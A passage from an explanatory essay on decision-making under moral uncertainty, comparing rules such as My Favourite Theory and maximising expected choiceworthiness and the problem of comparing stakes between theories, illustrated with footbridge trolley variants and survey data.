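Slow ranks first because it ties with Wait on the left and beats it on the right. Push would rank last even if it saved a million people. But suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the man will topple over the railing when she grabs his pack. The expected left-hand number for Slow is now −0.000001, which is below 0, so the theory requires her to wait. It would require the same if three million people were on the track. Under lexical priority, an agent must minimise the risk of killing before considering anything else. This violates one of the conditions for ordinary numbers, that a forbidden option stay forbidden when the probabilities change very slightly, because waiting is forbidden at zero risk but required at a risk of one in a million. Chad Lee-Stronach keeps lexical priority but lets the agent neglect sufficiently small probabilities,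 which again requires a cut-off.

The alternative is to use ordinary numbers but cap the value of saving lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, this value never exceeds 100, however many people the agent saves, while killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. The prohibition is then absolute when the killing is certain, since no rescue can make up for it, but the agent can accept a small risk of killing. To complete the example, suppose that saving *n* people is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 5), so saving three is worth 37.5. If taking the pack has a probability *p* of killing the man, its expected value is 37.5 − 1,000*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 3.75%. With more people on the track, the acceptable risk rises but never reaches 10%.

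This is much closer to how most deontologists treat everyday risks. The drawback is that each extra life counts for less than the one before. Under the same formula, saving 496 people for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving everyone on Earth, because 496 lives are worth just over 99 points and no number of lives is worth more than 100. It is hard to believe that the 497th person matters so little because 496 others are safe.

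Some deontologists think that no assignment of numbers to outcomes can capture everything that matters morally. If a man recklessly endangers someone and by luck does her no harm, he may still have wronged her. But an agent who values outcomes without regard to how likely other outcomes were must treat the reckless act as equivalent to one that was safe all along.

Whether the prohibition is absolute depends on whether the theory would still rank Push below Wait if there were five thousand people on the track. We can't determine that from the −10 in the footbridge table.

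### Where the credences come from

Nobody can estimate the probability that utilitarianism is true from past frequencies, as insurers do for house fires. For Sepielli, one of the most serious worries about treating moral doubt like ordinary doubt is that it involves assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims. Still, people find some moral views more plausible than others and can give reasons.

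Some of the reasons are arguments. Suppose part of the agent's credence in the deontological theory rests on the argument that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him. Thomson's looped track gives her a reason to doubt this explanation, so her credence in the theory should fall. How far depends on what else supports the theory, such as the man's right not to be shoved.

Her horror at the thought of pushing him may also be evidence, but its quality is uncertain. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist* describes an earlier experiment in which the order in which cases were presented influenced moral judgements, including those about versions of the footbridge and switch cases. The effect was similar for professional philosophers and academics from other fields. The order in which someone hears two stories can't affect what is right in either, so the agent should put less weight on a reaction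 that depends on it. She also can't assume that training has protected the experts from this effect.

There are also general reasons to avoid being nearly certain. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, points out that earlier generations widely accepted slavery and infant exposure, and infers that our descendants will probably find some of our own moral beliefs absurd. He adds that people tend to be overconfident on questions where we can check their answers. For example, when researchers ask for a range that is 90% likely to contain some date or quantity, the true figure falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. Nobody can run the same check on moral beliefs, but it would be surprising if people were better calibrated there, since philosophers don't even agree on a method for reaching moral conclusions.

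Finally, the agent can find out what other informed people think. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, give further details of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which ran from 15 October to 16 November. They invited regular faculty members in six mainly English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who had published in English. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 23% completed the survey. The percentages below include respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

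| Case | Sacrifice one to save five | Do not | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 63.4% | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Footbridge | 22.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |

PhilPapers' *Trolley problem*, the results page for the switch, also lists 7.7% of respondents as undecided, 6.2% as thinking there was no fact of the matter and 5.1% as finding the question too unclear. The weighted figures of 67% and 21% on the same page are a different measure. In departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, opposition to switching grew from 7.6% to 11.9%.

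Copying these percentages into the table as credences would be a mistake. They measure support for acts, and a philosopher might refuse to push for any of several reasons. The answers also aren't independent, since philosophers read the same articles and learn from one another, and the minority who responded may be unrepresentative. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

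*Moral Disagreement* (Tersman, 2021) sets out several ways in which philosophers who believe in objective moral truth try to explain moral disagreement away. People may disagree about non-moral facts, be swayed by self-interest or prejudice, or not have reflected enough. None of these explanations works well for the footbridge case, where the facts are fixed, the respondents have nothing to gain and many have known the arguments for years. Derek Parfit hoped that moral philosophers would eventually converge, since people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. Even if he is right, the agent can't tell today which view they will converge on.

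So people who are certain about the footbridge, on either side, can't simply dismiss those who disagree. It is less clear whether they should move all the way to a middling credence. In the same survey, 70% of respondents to a question about rational disagreement thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% denied it. If the majority is right, the agent may be entitled to keep a view that other reasonable people reject, though she would still need some reason to think that the mistake isn't hers. The disagreement seems enough to rule out a credence close to 0 or 1 in either theory, but it isn't enough to decide between 0.6 and 0.5. She can treat 0.6 as the middle of a range, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.7, and check whether her choice would be the same throughout.

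The survey is also a reason for her to question the two-column table. Of those who answered the question about normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality, compared with 32% for deontology and 31% for consequentialism. Some respondents endorsed more than one answer. By leaving virtue ethics out, the agent has in effect given it a credence of zero, which is hard to justify.

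### How finely to divide the theories

If she adds columns, she has to decide what counts as a separate theory. "Utilitarianism" covers many views, which differ over what welfare is and whose welfare counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman treat two views as versions of the same theory only if they could never disagree about what someone ought to do. This test is clear, but it produces very many theories. Prioritarians, for example, think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Each slightly different weighting would be a new theory, and the agent might have less than 1% credence in even the most likely theory on her list.

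In the footbridge case, she could divide utilitarianism, at 0.6, into three versions at 0.2 each. If they differ only about animals, all three assign the options values of 0, 3 and 4. Deontology, at 0.4, is now the most probable single theory, although nothing relevant to the trolley has changed. If she follows the most probable theory, she will change her mind about pushing the man only because she counted utilitarianism as three theories rather than one. If she weights each theory's values by her credence in it, the division makes no difference, because three versions at 0.2 have the same total influence as one theory at 0.6.

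She might avoid the problem by using narrower columns. MacAskill and colleagues allow a column to stand for part of a theory or for a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. This probably fits how most people doubt. Someone on a footbridge is more likely to wonder whether she may kill one person to save five than whether utilitarianism is true.

Jennifer Carr goes further in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020). According to Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), Carr proposes that the agent spread her credence over hypotheses about how valuable the options really are. Each hypothesis is a guess at the values that the correct theory, whichever it is, would assign to the options. The guesses share one unit, so the agent can average them without comparing one theory's values with another's.

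Aboodi agrees that the averaging is unproblematic once the hypotheses share a unit, but he asks how the agent could be justified in thinking that they do. He imagines someone who doesn't know whether to eat fish because he can't decide between Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and W. D. Ross, who believed in several irreducible duties. Suppose this person finds that each philosopher has endorsed a numerical function to maximise. He can forget the theories and work with the functions alone, but he has no reason to believe that a point in Singer's function is worth a point in Ross's, and Carr doesn't tell him how to convert between them.

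Aboodi thinks Carr's method can work when the doubt comes from the agent's own conflicting intuitions. In his example, Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish. She feels that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. She first assumes that the feeling is sound. On a scale where a morally neutral act is worth 0, she gives eating the fish 1 and avoiding it −1, because avoiding it would frustrate her. Then she assumes that the feeling is mistaken and keeps the same unit. The frustration is just as bad, so avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is now worth −6. She finds the two assumptions equally likely, so the expected value of eating the fish is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −6) = −2.5. The expected value of avoiding it is −1, which is higher, so she should avoid it.

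Inti doesn't need an exchange rate because she built both hypotheses herself, using the same unit for each. Aboodi points out that she could also call them theories, so the method doesn't depend on avoiding theories. The agent on the footbridge could justify her table in the same way if both columns came from her own intuitions. She would take the value of saving one life as her unit, suppose that the man's right not to be killed outweighs the needs of the five, and ask how bad pushing him would then be in that unit. If she took one column from a utilitarian friend and the other from a deontologist, she would be in the same position as the man choosing between Singer and Ross.

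## Choosing by probability alone, or by probability and stakes

The agent on the footbridge now needs a rule for choosing an option from her two-column table. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, compare three such rules. They call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the agent's beliefs would choose it. They use a separate word so that they can call an option appropriate even when every theory in the table forbids it, as with Susan's decision to split the drug.

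- Under My Favourite Theory, an option is appropriate exactly when it is permissible according to the theory in which the agent has most credence.
- Under My Favourite Option, an option is appropriate exactly when no other option is more likely to be permissible.
- Under the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, an option is appropriate exactly when no other option has a higher expected choiceworthiness.

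To find the expected choiceworthiness (EC) of an option A, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is her credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. Each theory in the footbridge table permits only the option with its highest number, so the figures are as follows.

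| Option | Probability of being permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 0) = 0 |
| Slow | 0 | (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × −1) = 1.4 |
| Push | 0.6 | (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × −10) = −1.6 |

My Favourite Theory selects Push, because she has more credence in utilitarianism than in deontology. My Favourite Option also selects Push, because it is most likely to be permissible. The third rule selects Slow, although neither theory ranks it first. She gives up one point on the utilitarian theory by taking the pack instead of pushing the man, but avoids losing nine on the deontological one.

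She was unsure whether her credence in utilitarianism should be 0.6 or another figure between 0.5 and 0.7. This makes no difference under the third rule, which selects Slow for any credence between 0.25 and 0.9. The other two rules never select Slow. If her credence in utilitarianism drops from 0.51 to 0.49, their choice switches from killing the man to leaving him alone, which is a large change for a difference of two percentage points. However, unlike the third rule, they don't need the assumption that a point in one column is worth a point in the other.

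### Following one theory

My Favourite Theory is simple, and the agent can use it even if her favourite theory only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. But the simple version has trouble when two theories tie for most probable. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may do whatever either view permits, he can sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

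The simple version also lets Jane order the foie gras if her favourite theory permits both dishes, even though she would risk doing wrong for nothing.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman repaired both faults in their 2014 defence of the rule. As MacAskill and Ord set out their version, an option has to meet two conditions:

- It is permissible according to a theory that is at least as credible as any other. If several theories tie for first place, the agent must not have violated this one more recently than the others.
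- No theory requires a rival option instead of this one, unless some theory that is at least as credible requires this one instead of the rival.

The first condition stops John, because on Thursday the view he has violated most recently is the pro-choice one. The second requires Jane to order the risotto. If her favourite theory permits both dishes, she must consult her second favourite, then her third, until one of them settles the matter.

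The repaired rule still depends on how the agent counts theories. If she splits utilitarianism into two versions that have rival accounts of welfare but agree about the trolley, with 0.3 credence in each, deontology becomes her favourite theory at 0.4 and the rule selects Wait instead of Push. The other two rules give the same answers as before, because Push still has a 0.6 probability of being permissible and the expected values don't change.

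Gustafsson and Torpman's test for counting theories separates any two views that could ever disagree, so it doesn't help here. MacAskill and Ord think it makes the problem worse. In their example, Tracy can distribute a larger total benefit unequally or a slightly smaller one equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, but she is unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get, so she divides the 98% evenly among 98 versions of prioritarianism. All 98 favour the equal distribution. But the test counts each version as a separate theory, which makes utilitarianism her favourite. Under this rule she should therefore choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98% sure that this choice is wrong.

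Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, turned against it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), where he argues that in some cases it prescribes a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices.

An invented case shows how a sequence can go wrong. Ruth is deciding what to do with a town's old quarter. Her credence is evenly split between a theory on which only welfare matters and one on which only beauty does. Before deciding, she will read a book in defence of each. She expects to end up with 0.6 credence in one theory and 0.4 in the other, but she can't predict which she will favour.

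| Option | Only welfare matters | Only beauty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Clear it for housing | 1 | −10 |
| Empty it for a museum | −10 | 1 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ruth's policy is to follow her favourite theory. She will build the housing if she ends up favouring welfare and the museum if she ends up favouring beauty. If only welfare matters and her final credences are well calibrated, there is a 60% chance that she will favour welfare and a 40% chance that she will favour beauty, so the expected value of her policy is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −10) = −3.4. It is also −3.4 if only beauty matters. Leaving the quarter alone is worth 0 on either theory. Before she starts reading, Ruth can therefore see that her policy is worse than doing nothing according to every theory she takes seriously, without having to compare a point of welfare to a point of beauty. She could commit in advance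 to leaving the quarter alone, but then she would have to act against whichever theory became her favourite.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson extends his argument to Tarsney's 2017 variant, in which the agent averages theories whose contents allow comparison and then follows the most plausible of the resulting groups. Gustafsson hasn't adopted the third rule, however. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd list him among the philosophers who doubt that stakes can be compared across theories at all.

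### Going round in a circle

My Favourite Option gives Tracy the right answer, because she adds up her credence in all the theories that permit an option. It goes wrong when she makes several choices in a row. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, which rank four options like this:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
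| First | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Second | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Third | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula has chosen A, and someone offers to swap it for B. B is better on the second and third theories, which together have 67% of her credence, so she accepts. Next she can exchange B for C, which is better on the first and second theories, with 66%. She accepts again. Finally she can exchange C for A′, which is better on the first and third theories, with 67%. She ends up with A′, which is worse than A on all three theories. Someone could repeat the process with ever worse versions of A until she held something terrible.

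If Ursula foresaw all three offers, she could refuse the first, but that would mean abandoning the rule. The fault also appears without a sequence of offers. If she could choose from all four options at once, the rule would select B, which is best on the most probable theory. If A and A′ then became unavailable, it would select C. This violates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency, which requires an option that is permissible in a larger set to remain permissible in any smaller set that includes it.

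The two-column footbridge table can't produce a cycle like Ursula's, because utilitarianism, with a probability of 0.6, outweighs deontology in every pairwise choice. Such a cycle becomes possible once the agent adds a column for virtue ethics, which she has good reason to do.

### Letting stakes count

The cycle arises because My Favourite Option depends on which option each theory prefers but not on how strongly. MacAskill and Ord think strength of preference matters even in a single choice.

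In *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, Barry and Tomlin (2016) support this with the case of a woman deciding whether to end her pregnancy. She is 51% confident that abortion is permissible, but accepts that if it is wrong, it is akin to murder. She is certain that carrying the pregnancy to term is permissible. My Favourite Theory permits the abortion, which they find highly implausible because people don't ordinarily take a 49% risk of doing something so serious.

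The case counts against the simple version of the rule but not the repaired one. Her favourite view permits both options, so Gustafsson and Torpman's second condition requires her to follow the other view and continue the pregnancy. My Favourite Option gives the same result, since continuing is certain to be permissible.

A better test is a case where each view forbids what the other requires. MacAskill and Ord describe someone who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. On that view, holding back would be slightly wrong, while on the other, going ahead would be gravely wrong. Under both rules that ignore stakes, she should go ahead, and changing how they handle ties would not alter that. MacAskill and Ord think going ahead would be reckless.

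Even a rule that takes stakes into account can fail if it uses them only to pick a theory. Barry and Tomlin consider such a rule, based on a suggestion by Jacob Ross. For each theory, the agent measures the stakes as the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the options. She multiplies this by her credence in the theory and acts on the theory with the highest score. In the footbridge case, the utilitarian options average 2⅓, which is 1⅔ below the best, so utilitarianism scores 0.6 × 1⅔ = 1. The deontological options average −3⅔, which is 3⅔ below the best, so deontology scores 0.4 × 3⅔, or about 1.47. Under this rule, she should act on deontology and let five people die.

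But she could have saved three of them by taking the pack, which is only a minor wrong even on the strict theory. Under a rule of this kind, she could never choose the pack, because it isn't the best option on either theory. MacAskill and Ord make the same point with Susan, who is certain that splitting the drug is wrong. She has to choose an option rather than a theory.

### Whether moral doubt is like other doubt

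These cases support taking stakes into account, but stakes can be combined with probabilities in many ways. MacAskill and Ord favour a weighted average because the standard theory of choice handles ordinary uncertainty that way. People can be uncertain about claims in biology or mathematics, and about claims that are necessarily true or just happen to be true, and nobody thinks each kind needs its own decision theory. Making an exception for moral claims would be arbitrary.

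MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to fundamental moral claims even if their truth, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit couldn't have been different, but a person who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet.

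In MacAskill and Ord's other example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and Ord find this bizarre. Excluders have to accept something like it, since they hold that empirical doubt, but not moral doubt, should affect her choice.

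MacAskill and Ord claim that agents should treat moral and empirical uncertainty alike, whatever the right treatment is. So if Lara Buchak is right that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possibilities, a morally uncertain person may do so too.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, doubt the analogy for three reasons. The first is that a gambler can count every outcome in dollars, whereas moral theories may have no common unit. An absolutist deontologist divides acts into permitted and prohibited, while "scalar" utilitarianism only ranks them as better or worse, and it is hard to see how one scale could measure both. This is a serious limit on the rule, which MacAskill and Ord concede applies only where stakes are comparable. They think stakes sometimes are comparable. For example, giving to Oxfam is clearly more important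 on Peter Singer's view of our duties to the poor than on the commonsense view, and the two views agree about most other things.

The second reason is that an expected value identifies the best gamble, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise. The third is that the rule rarely allows a donor to divide her money in proportion to her credences, as many philanthropists do. In their example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If a dollar to the worse cause counts as 1 on either theory, the expected values per dollar are:

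- Deworming: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4
- Soup kitchens: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6

Deworming is the better use of every dollar, so she should give it everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60–40.

However, this last example doesn't separate moral doubt from empirical doubt. If the donor had no moral doubts but was only 60% sure that deworming was the more effective charity, the calculation would be the same, and she would do the most expected good by giving it everything. Anyone who still wants her to split the money when her doubt is moral must think that a moral theory has some claim to a share which a hypothesis about deworming doesn't. This is the second reason again, and the disagreement about the analogy is mostly about whether to accept it. People will find gambling natural if they see moral theories as guesses at the truth, but will want a compromise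 if they see them as something like parties to a dispute.

### Whether any sacrifice stays optional

Most people believe that some good deeds, which philosophers call supererogatory, go beyond duty. Critics say that maximising expected choiceworthiness leaves almost no room for such deeds. In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's case Self Sacrifice, a trolley is heading for five strangers, and you can stop it only by putting your legs in its way and losing them. You are confident in a commonsense theory on which the sacrifice is admirable but optional. You also have some credence in a demanding theory on which it would be seriously wrong to refuse.

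If commonsense morality ranks the sacrifice as at least as choiceworthy as refusing, the sacrifice has the higher expected value and you must make it. If commonsense morality ranks it lower, because of your own interest in keeping your legs, you may have to make the sacrifice or it may be inappropriate to make it, depending on the probabilities and stakes. You have a choice only if the two expected values are exactly equal, however confident you are that morality leaves the matter up to you. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this implausible.

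The same thing happens with charitable giving. In Nets or Wheels, a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks him to donate the money to save a child's life. He is confident that he may refuse, but has some credence in Singer's view that refusing would be seriously wrong. Both views permit giving, so it carries no moral risk, and it seems that he should give however little credence he has in Singer's view. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of My Favourite Theory also implies that he should give, because his favourite theory permits both options and the choice then depends on his second favourite, Singer's view.

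MacAskill and Ord offer two replies. One is that the objection involves counting the same consideration twice. If George thinks morality can't demand so much, he should already have lowered his credence in Singer's view, and he can't use the point again to reject the rule.

Their other reply is that the argument overlooks that George may have most reason to spend the money on himself if Singer is wrong. Giving it away would then be a small mistake, which he has to weigh against the grave mistake of not giving if Singer is right. MacAskill and Ord put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. They think most people would call it wrong to refuse to spend that sum to save a drowning child, even if the money only prevented a one-in-ten chance of drowning. They infer that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so George should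 give if he has at least 10% credence in Singer's view. The intuition is less clear for a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the ratio of the stakes is therefore below 100, he may keep the money when his credence is under 1%.

These figures show that the rule doesn't automatically require George to give, but it still doesn't leave the choice to him. Giving the money away would be inappropriate below the cut-off, and keeping it would be inappropriate above it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that this misdescribes commonsense morality, which lets him decide and doesn't tell him to put himself first.

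Their own solution gives each option two numbers. Its requiring strength measures how far the reasons for it count towards making it obligatory, and its justifying strength measures how far they count towards making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.

They take their example from Daniel Muñoz, who holds that people have waivable rights over their own bodies. Your right to your legs can justify you in refusing to give them up, but it doesn't require you to keep them. In the table, the first number in each pair is requiring strength and the second is justifying strength. The figures assume that you would have to sacrifice your legs if there were ten people on the track, and that you have equal credence in Muñoz's view and Singer's.

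| Option | Muñoz's view | Singer's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5, 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 5.25 |
| Rescue | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Kaczmarek and Lloyd's rule applies the test for permissibility to the averages. Refusing has a justifying strength of 5.25, which exceeds the rescue's requiring strength of 5, so you may refuse. You may also rescue. If there were eight people on the track, the requiring strength would be 8 and you would have to save them. With five people, you may refuse as long as your credence in Muñoz's view is at least about 47%. Whether you may refuse therefore depends on how confident you are in that view, as it should. For theories on which the two strengths never differ, the rule is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it would still select the pack on the footbridge.

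The rule can be too permissive. Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe an agent who is 99.9% sure that nothing justifies an option with strong reasons against it. Her remaining 0.1% credence is that the option has a justifying strength of 100,000, so the average is 100, which may be enough to make the option appropriate. They reply that she can still recognise it as much the worse choice, but that would be a poor excuse if she had actually chosen it.

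A rule that minimised expected wrongness would avoid this, but it would require George to give and you to lose your legs, because the generous option in each case has no chance of being wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead divide George's savings between the theories in proportion to his credences. If he has 20% credence in Singer's view, a fifth of the money goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, and he may spend the rest on either bed nets or the car.

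Barry and Tomlin attribute the trouble to confusing two questions. A person in moral doubt can ask what it would be best for her to do or which options she may choose from, and the answers may differ. They propose answering the second question by assessing sets of options instead of single ones. In Self Sacrifice, the agent would compare being free to rescue or refuse with being bound to rescue, so a theory on which this freedom matters could count in favour of her having it. Barry and Tomlin admit that their approach makes it even harder to compare stakes across theories, because the agent has to compare the value of whole sets.

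A benevolent agent may not find this objection persuasive in her own case, since she does not want to keep the car. But she also has to decide what she may ask of other people. If she told George he had to give up his savings, she would want a better reason than a small credence in Singer's view.

### Whether the average exists

All of this assumes that options have an expected choiceworthiness. Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that they don't. He presents impossibility results, proofs that certain claims can't all be true together. If a moral theory is defined in ways he considers reasonable and extremely minimal, expected choiceworthiness is undefined. More generally, any theory of choice under moral uncertainty must have pathological results.

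The second claim is more worrying, because it would leave the agent with no better rule. But neither claim can mean that her calculation on the footbridge fails, because sums over two theories and six finite numbers always have an answer. For Slow, it is 1.4. A defender can therefore apply the rule only to a short list of theories with finite values, rather than to everything that fits a minimal definition of a moral theory.

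Like leaving out virtue ethics, that means the agent gives no credence to theories that might be true. MacAskill and Ord themselves say that real people should have some credence in theories on which an act is infinitely wrong and in others on which it is infinitely right, and that this is enough to leave the act's expected value undefined. The agent can use a short list of theories as a working approximation, but she needs a reason to think the omitted theories wouldn't change the answer.

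### Using the agent's own desires

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks that the rule's problems come from taking its numbers from the theories. He illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who could give her money to an effective malaria charity or to her family. She has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory that values these options at 1,000 and 10, and 0.6 credence in a family-centred theory that values them at 40 and 60. The expected values are:

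- Charity: (0.4 × 1,000) + (0.6 × 40) = 424
- Family: (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 60) = 40

The less probable theory determines the choice because its numbers are so large. Makins accepts that stakes should count, but objects that a theory with large enough numbers would determine every choice, even for a person almost certain that it was false. The rule also lacks the numbers it needs if one of her theories is the Ten Commandments, which don't rank acts or measure how wrong they are.

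He points out that ordinary decision theory works with a person's preferences. In his version, the agent supposes that each theory is true in turn and asks how much she would want each option on that supposition. If d(A|T₁) is how much she would want A supposing that the first theory is true, the expected desirability (ED) of A is:

ED(A) = d(A|T₁) × C(T₁) + d(A|T₂) × C(T₂) + … + d(A|Tₙ) × C(Tₙ)

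For example, someone wondering whether to tell a friend that he sings badly can suppose that lying is always forbidden and ask how much she would want to be honest if that were true. The prohibition doesn't come with a number, but she can supply one. Her numbers for each theory all measure the strength of her own desires, so she doesn't have to convert one theory's unit into another's.

Richard Bradley has argued that comparisons like this are confused, because a person can compare two prospects only under the same supposition. Makins replies that people compare beliefs across different suppositions all the time. It makes sense to ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

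A harder problem for Makins's rule is that it does not stop a person from wanting the wrong things. Suppose someone on the footbridge cares a lot about saving lives and very little about rights. Supposing utilitarianism is true, she values the options at 0, 3 and 4, as before. Supposing the deontological theory is true, she is only slightly reluctant to push the man, and values them at 0, 0 and −1. Slow now has an expected desirability of 1.8 and Push has one of 2.0, so by his rule she should push him. Makins accepts such results. His rule is about choosing the best means to one's ends, and a person who follows it perfectly may still deserve moral criticism for her ends.

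His rule makes the least difference to someone who is completely conscientious. If she supposes that the man has a right not to be killed, she will want to respect that right as much as it matters according to the theory, and a theory that assigns enormous numbers will influence her as much as it did before. She also has to work out how strong that desire would be compared with the desire she would have to save the five if she supposed he had no such right.

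## Comparing what is at stake between theories

The agent on the footbridge decided to take the pack by assuming that one point in the utilitarian column is worth as much as one point in the deontological column. That assumption is unjustified because the unit in each column is arbitrary.

To see how much depends on the assumption, she can multiply the deontological column by a factor k. This is an exchange rate: one deontological point is worth k utilitarian points. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is now:

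- Wait: 0
- Slow: (0.6 × 3) − (0.4 × k) = 1.8 − 0.4k
- Push: (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 10k) = 2.4 − 4k

Push beats Slow when 2.4 − 4k is greater than 1.8 − 0.4k, which is when k is below 1/6. Slow beats Wait when 0.4k is less than 1.8, so k must be below 4.5. She should therefore push the man if k is below 1/6, take his pack if k is between 1/6 and 4.5, and wait if k is above 4.5. Her credences and both theories' rankings are the same throughout, so if she were free to choose the exchange rate, she could reach any of the three verdicts.

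The middle band is wide, with an upper limit 27 times its lower one. If her credence in utilitarianism could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, Slow is still best whenever k is between about 0.26 and 3. A rough estimate of the rate would therefore be enough, provided that such a rate exists.

### Whether any rate exists

Tarsney uses another footbridge case to show what is odd about such a rate. His agent is evenly split between Kantianism and utilitarianism. It seems plausible that she should not push the man if doing so would save only two people, but that she should push him if the trolley is about to hit a nuclear power station and kill 10,000. So there must be a tipping point in between, or at least a zone with edges. Suppose it is 27.38 lives. It is hard to see what could make that the right number, rather than 3 or 12π, or how anyone could find out that it was right. An agent who has to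 guess the rate may be no better off than one who guesses which theory is true.

Edward Gracely, whom Tarsney quotes, thinks there is no fact about how the stakes in one moral theory compare with those in another. According to Gracely, "terrible wrong" has a meaning only inside a moral code, and there is no outside scale of wrongness for comparing a code on which extramarital sex is a terrible wrong with one on which it is tolerable, even though people feel able to compare them. He adds that if only one moral theory is true, anyone who weighs several is mostly comparing false theories with one another, and he sees no reason to expect a valid method for that.

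James Hudson made a similar argument with numbers. His agent has 0.6 credence that pleasure is the only good and 0.4 that self-realisation is. She can produce either ten units of pleasure and two of self-realisation, or nine of pleasure and thirty of self-realisation. The second option gives up only one unit of pleasure to gain 28 of self-realisation. But she is certain that one of these goods is worthless, and therefore that they have no common measure, so Hudson concludes that she can't hedge at all.

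Hedden objects, in a passage MacAskill and colleagues quote, that even a natural-looking exchange rate between theories can give absurd results. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the greatest happiness per person. Suppose we count a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness, and a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If people start with one unit each, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by a half. An agent should then adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden thinks other rates would only produce absurd results in different cases, because the average view will dominate for small increases in population and the total view for large ones. However, MacAskill and colleagues report that Hilary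 Greaves and Toby Ord, who examined these two theories in depth, are inclined to accept the result.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that pairs of theories that are hard to compare show at most that some theories are incomparable, and that other pairs seem easy to compare. For example, killing animals is a much graver wrong if they have rights like ours than if they don't. They also point out that we readily understand the claim that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination, a comparison close to the one Gracely rejects.

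A sceptic could say that this is only a claim about rank, and that Jane puts extramarital sex nearer the bottom of her list of acts than James does. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rank would not explain why someone unsure about animal rights should skip the chicken even if she thinks eating it is probably slightly better. The animal example seems stronger than the one about James and Jane, which may show only that we can compare how strongly two people feel. In the animal example, the two views differ on only one point, so we can hold the rest fixed.

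Tarsney argues persuasively that even if nobody can compare utilitarianism with absolutist deontology, that is no reason to stop hedging between theories that can be compared.

### Shared values

Sepielli and Tarsney both look for the exchange rate in what the theories have in common. In what Tarsney calls the Easy Case, an agent is certain that pleasure is good and that she should maximise expected value, but unsure whether beauty is also good. She divides her credence between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values both and trades them off at a fixed rate. A unit of pleasure has the same value on both theories, so she can measure beauty in units of pleasure at the second theory's rate, then discount it by the probability that it has no value. For instance, if she has 0.3 credence in the second theory, beauty worth 20 units of pleasure on that theory adds 6 units to an option's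 expected value.

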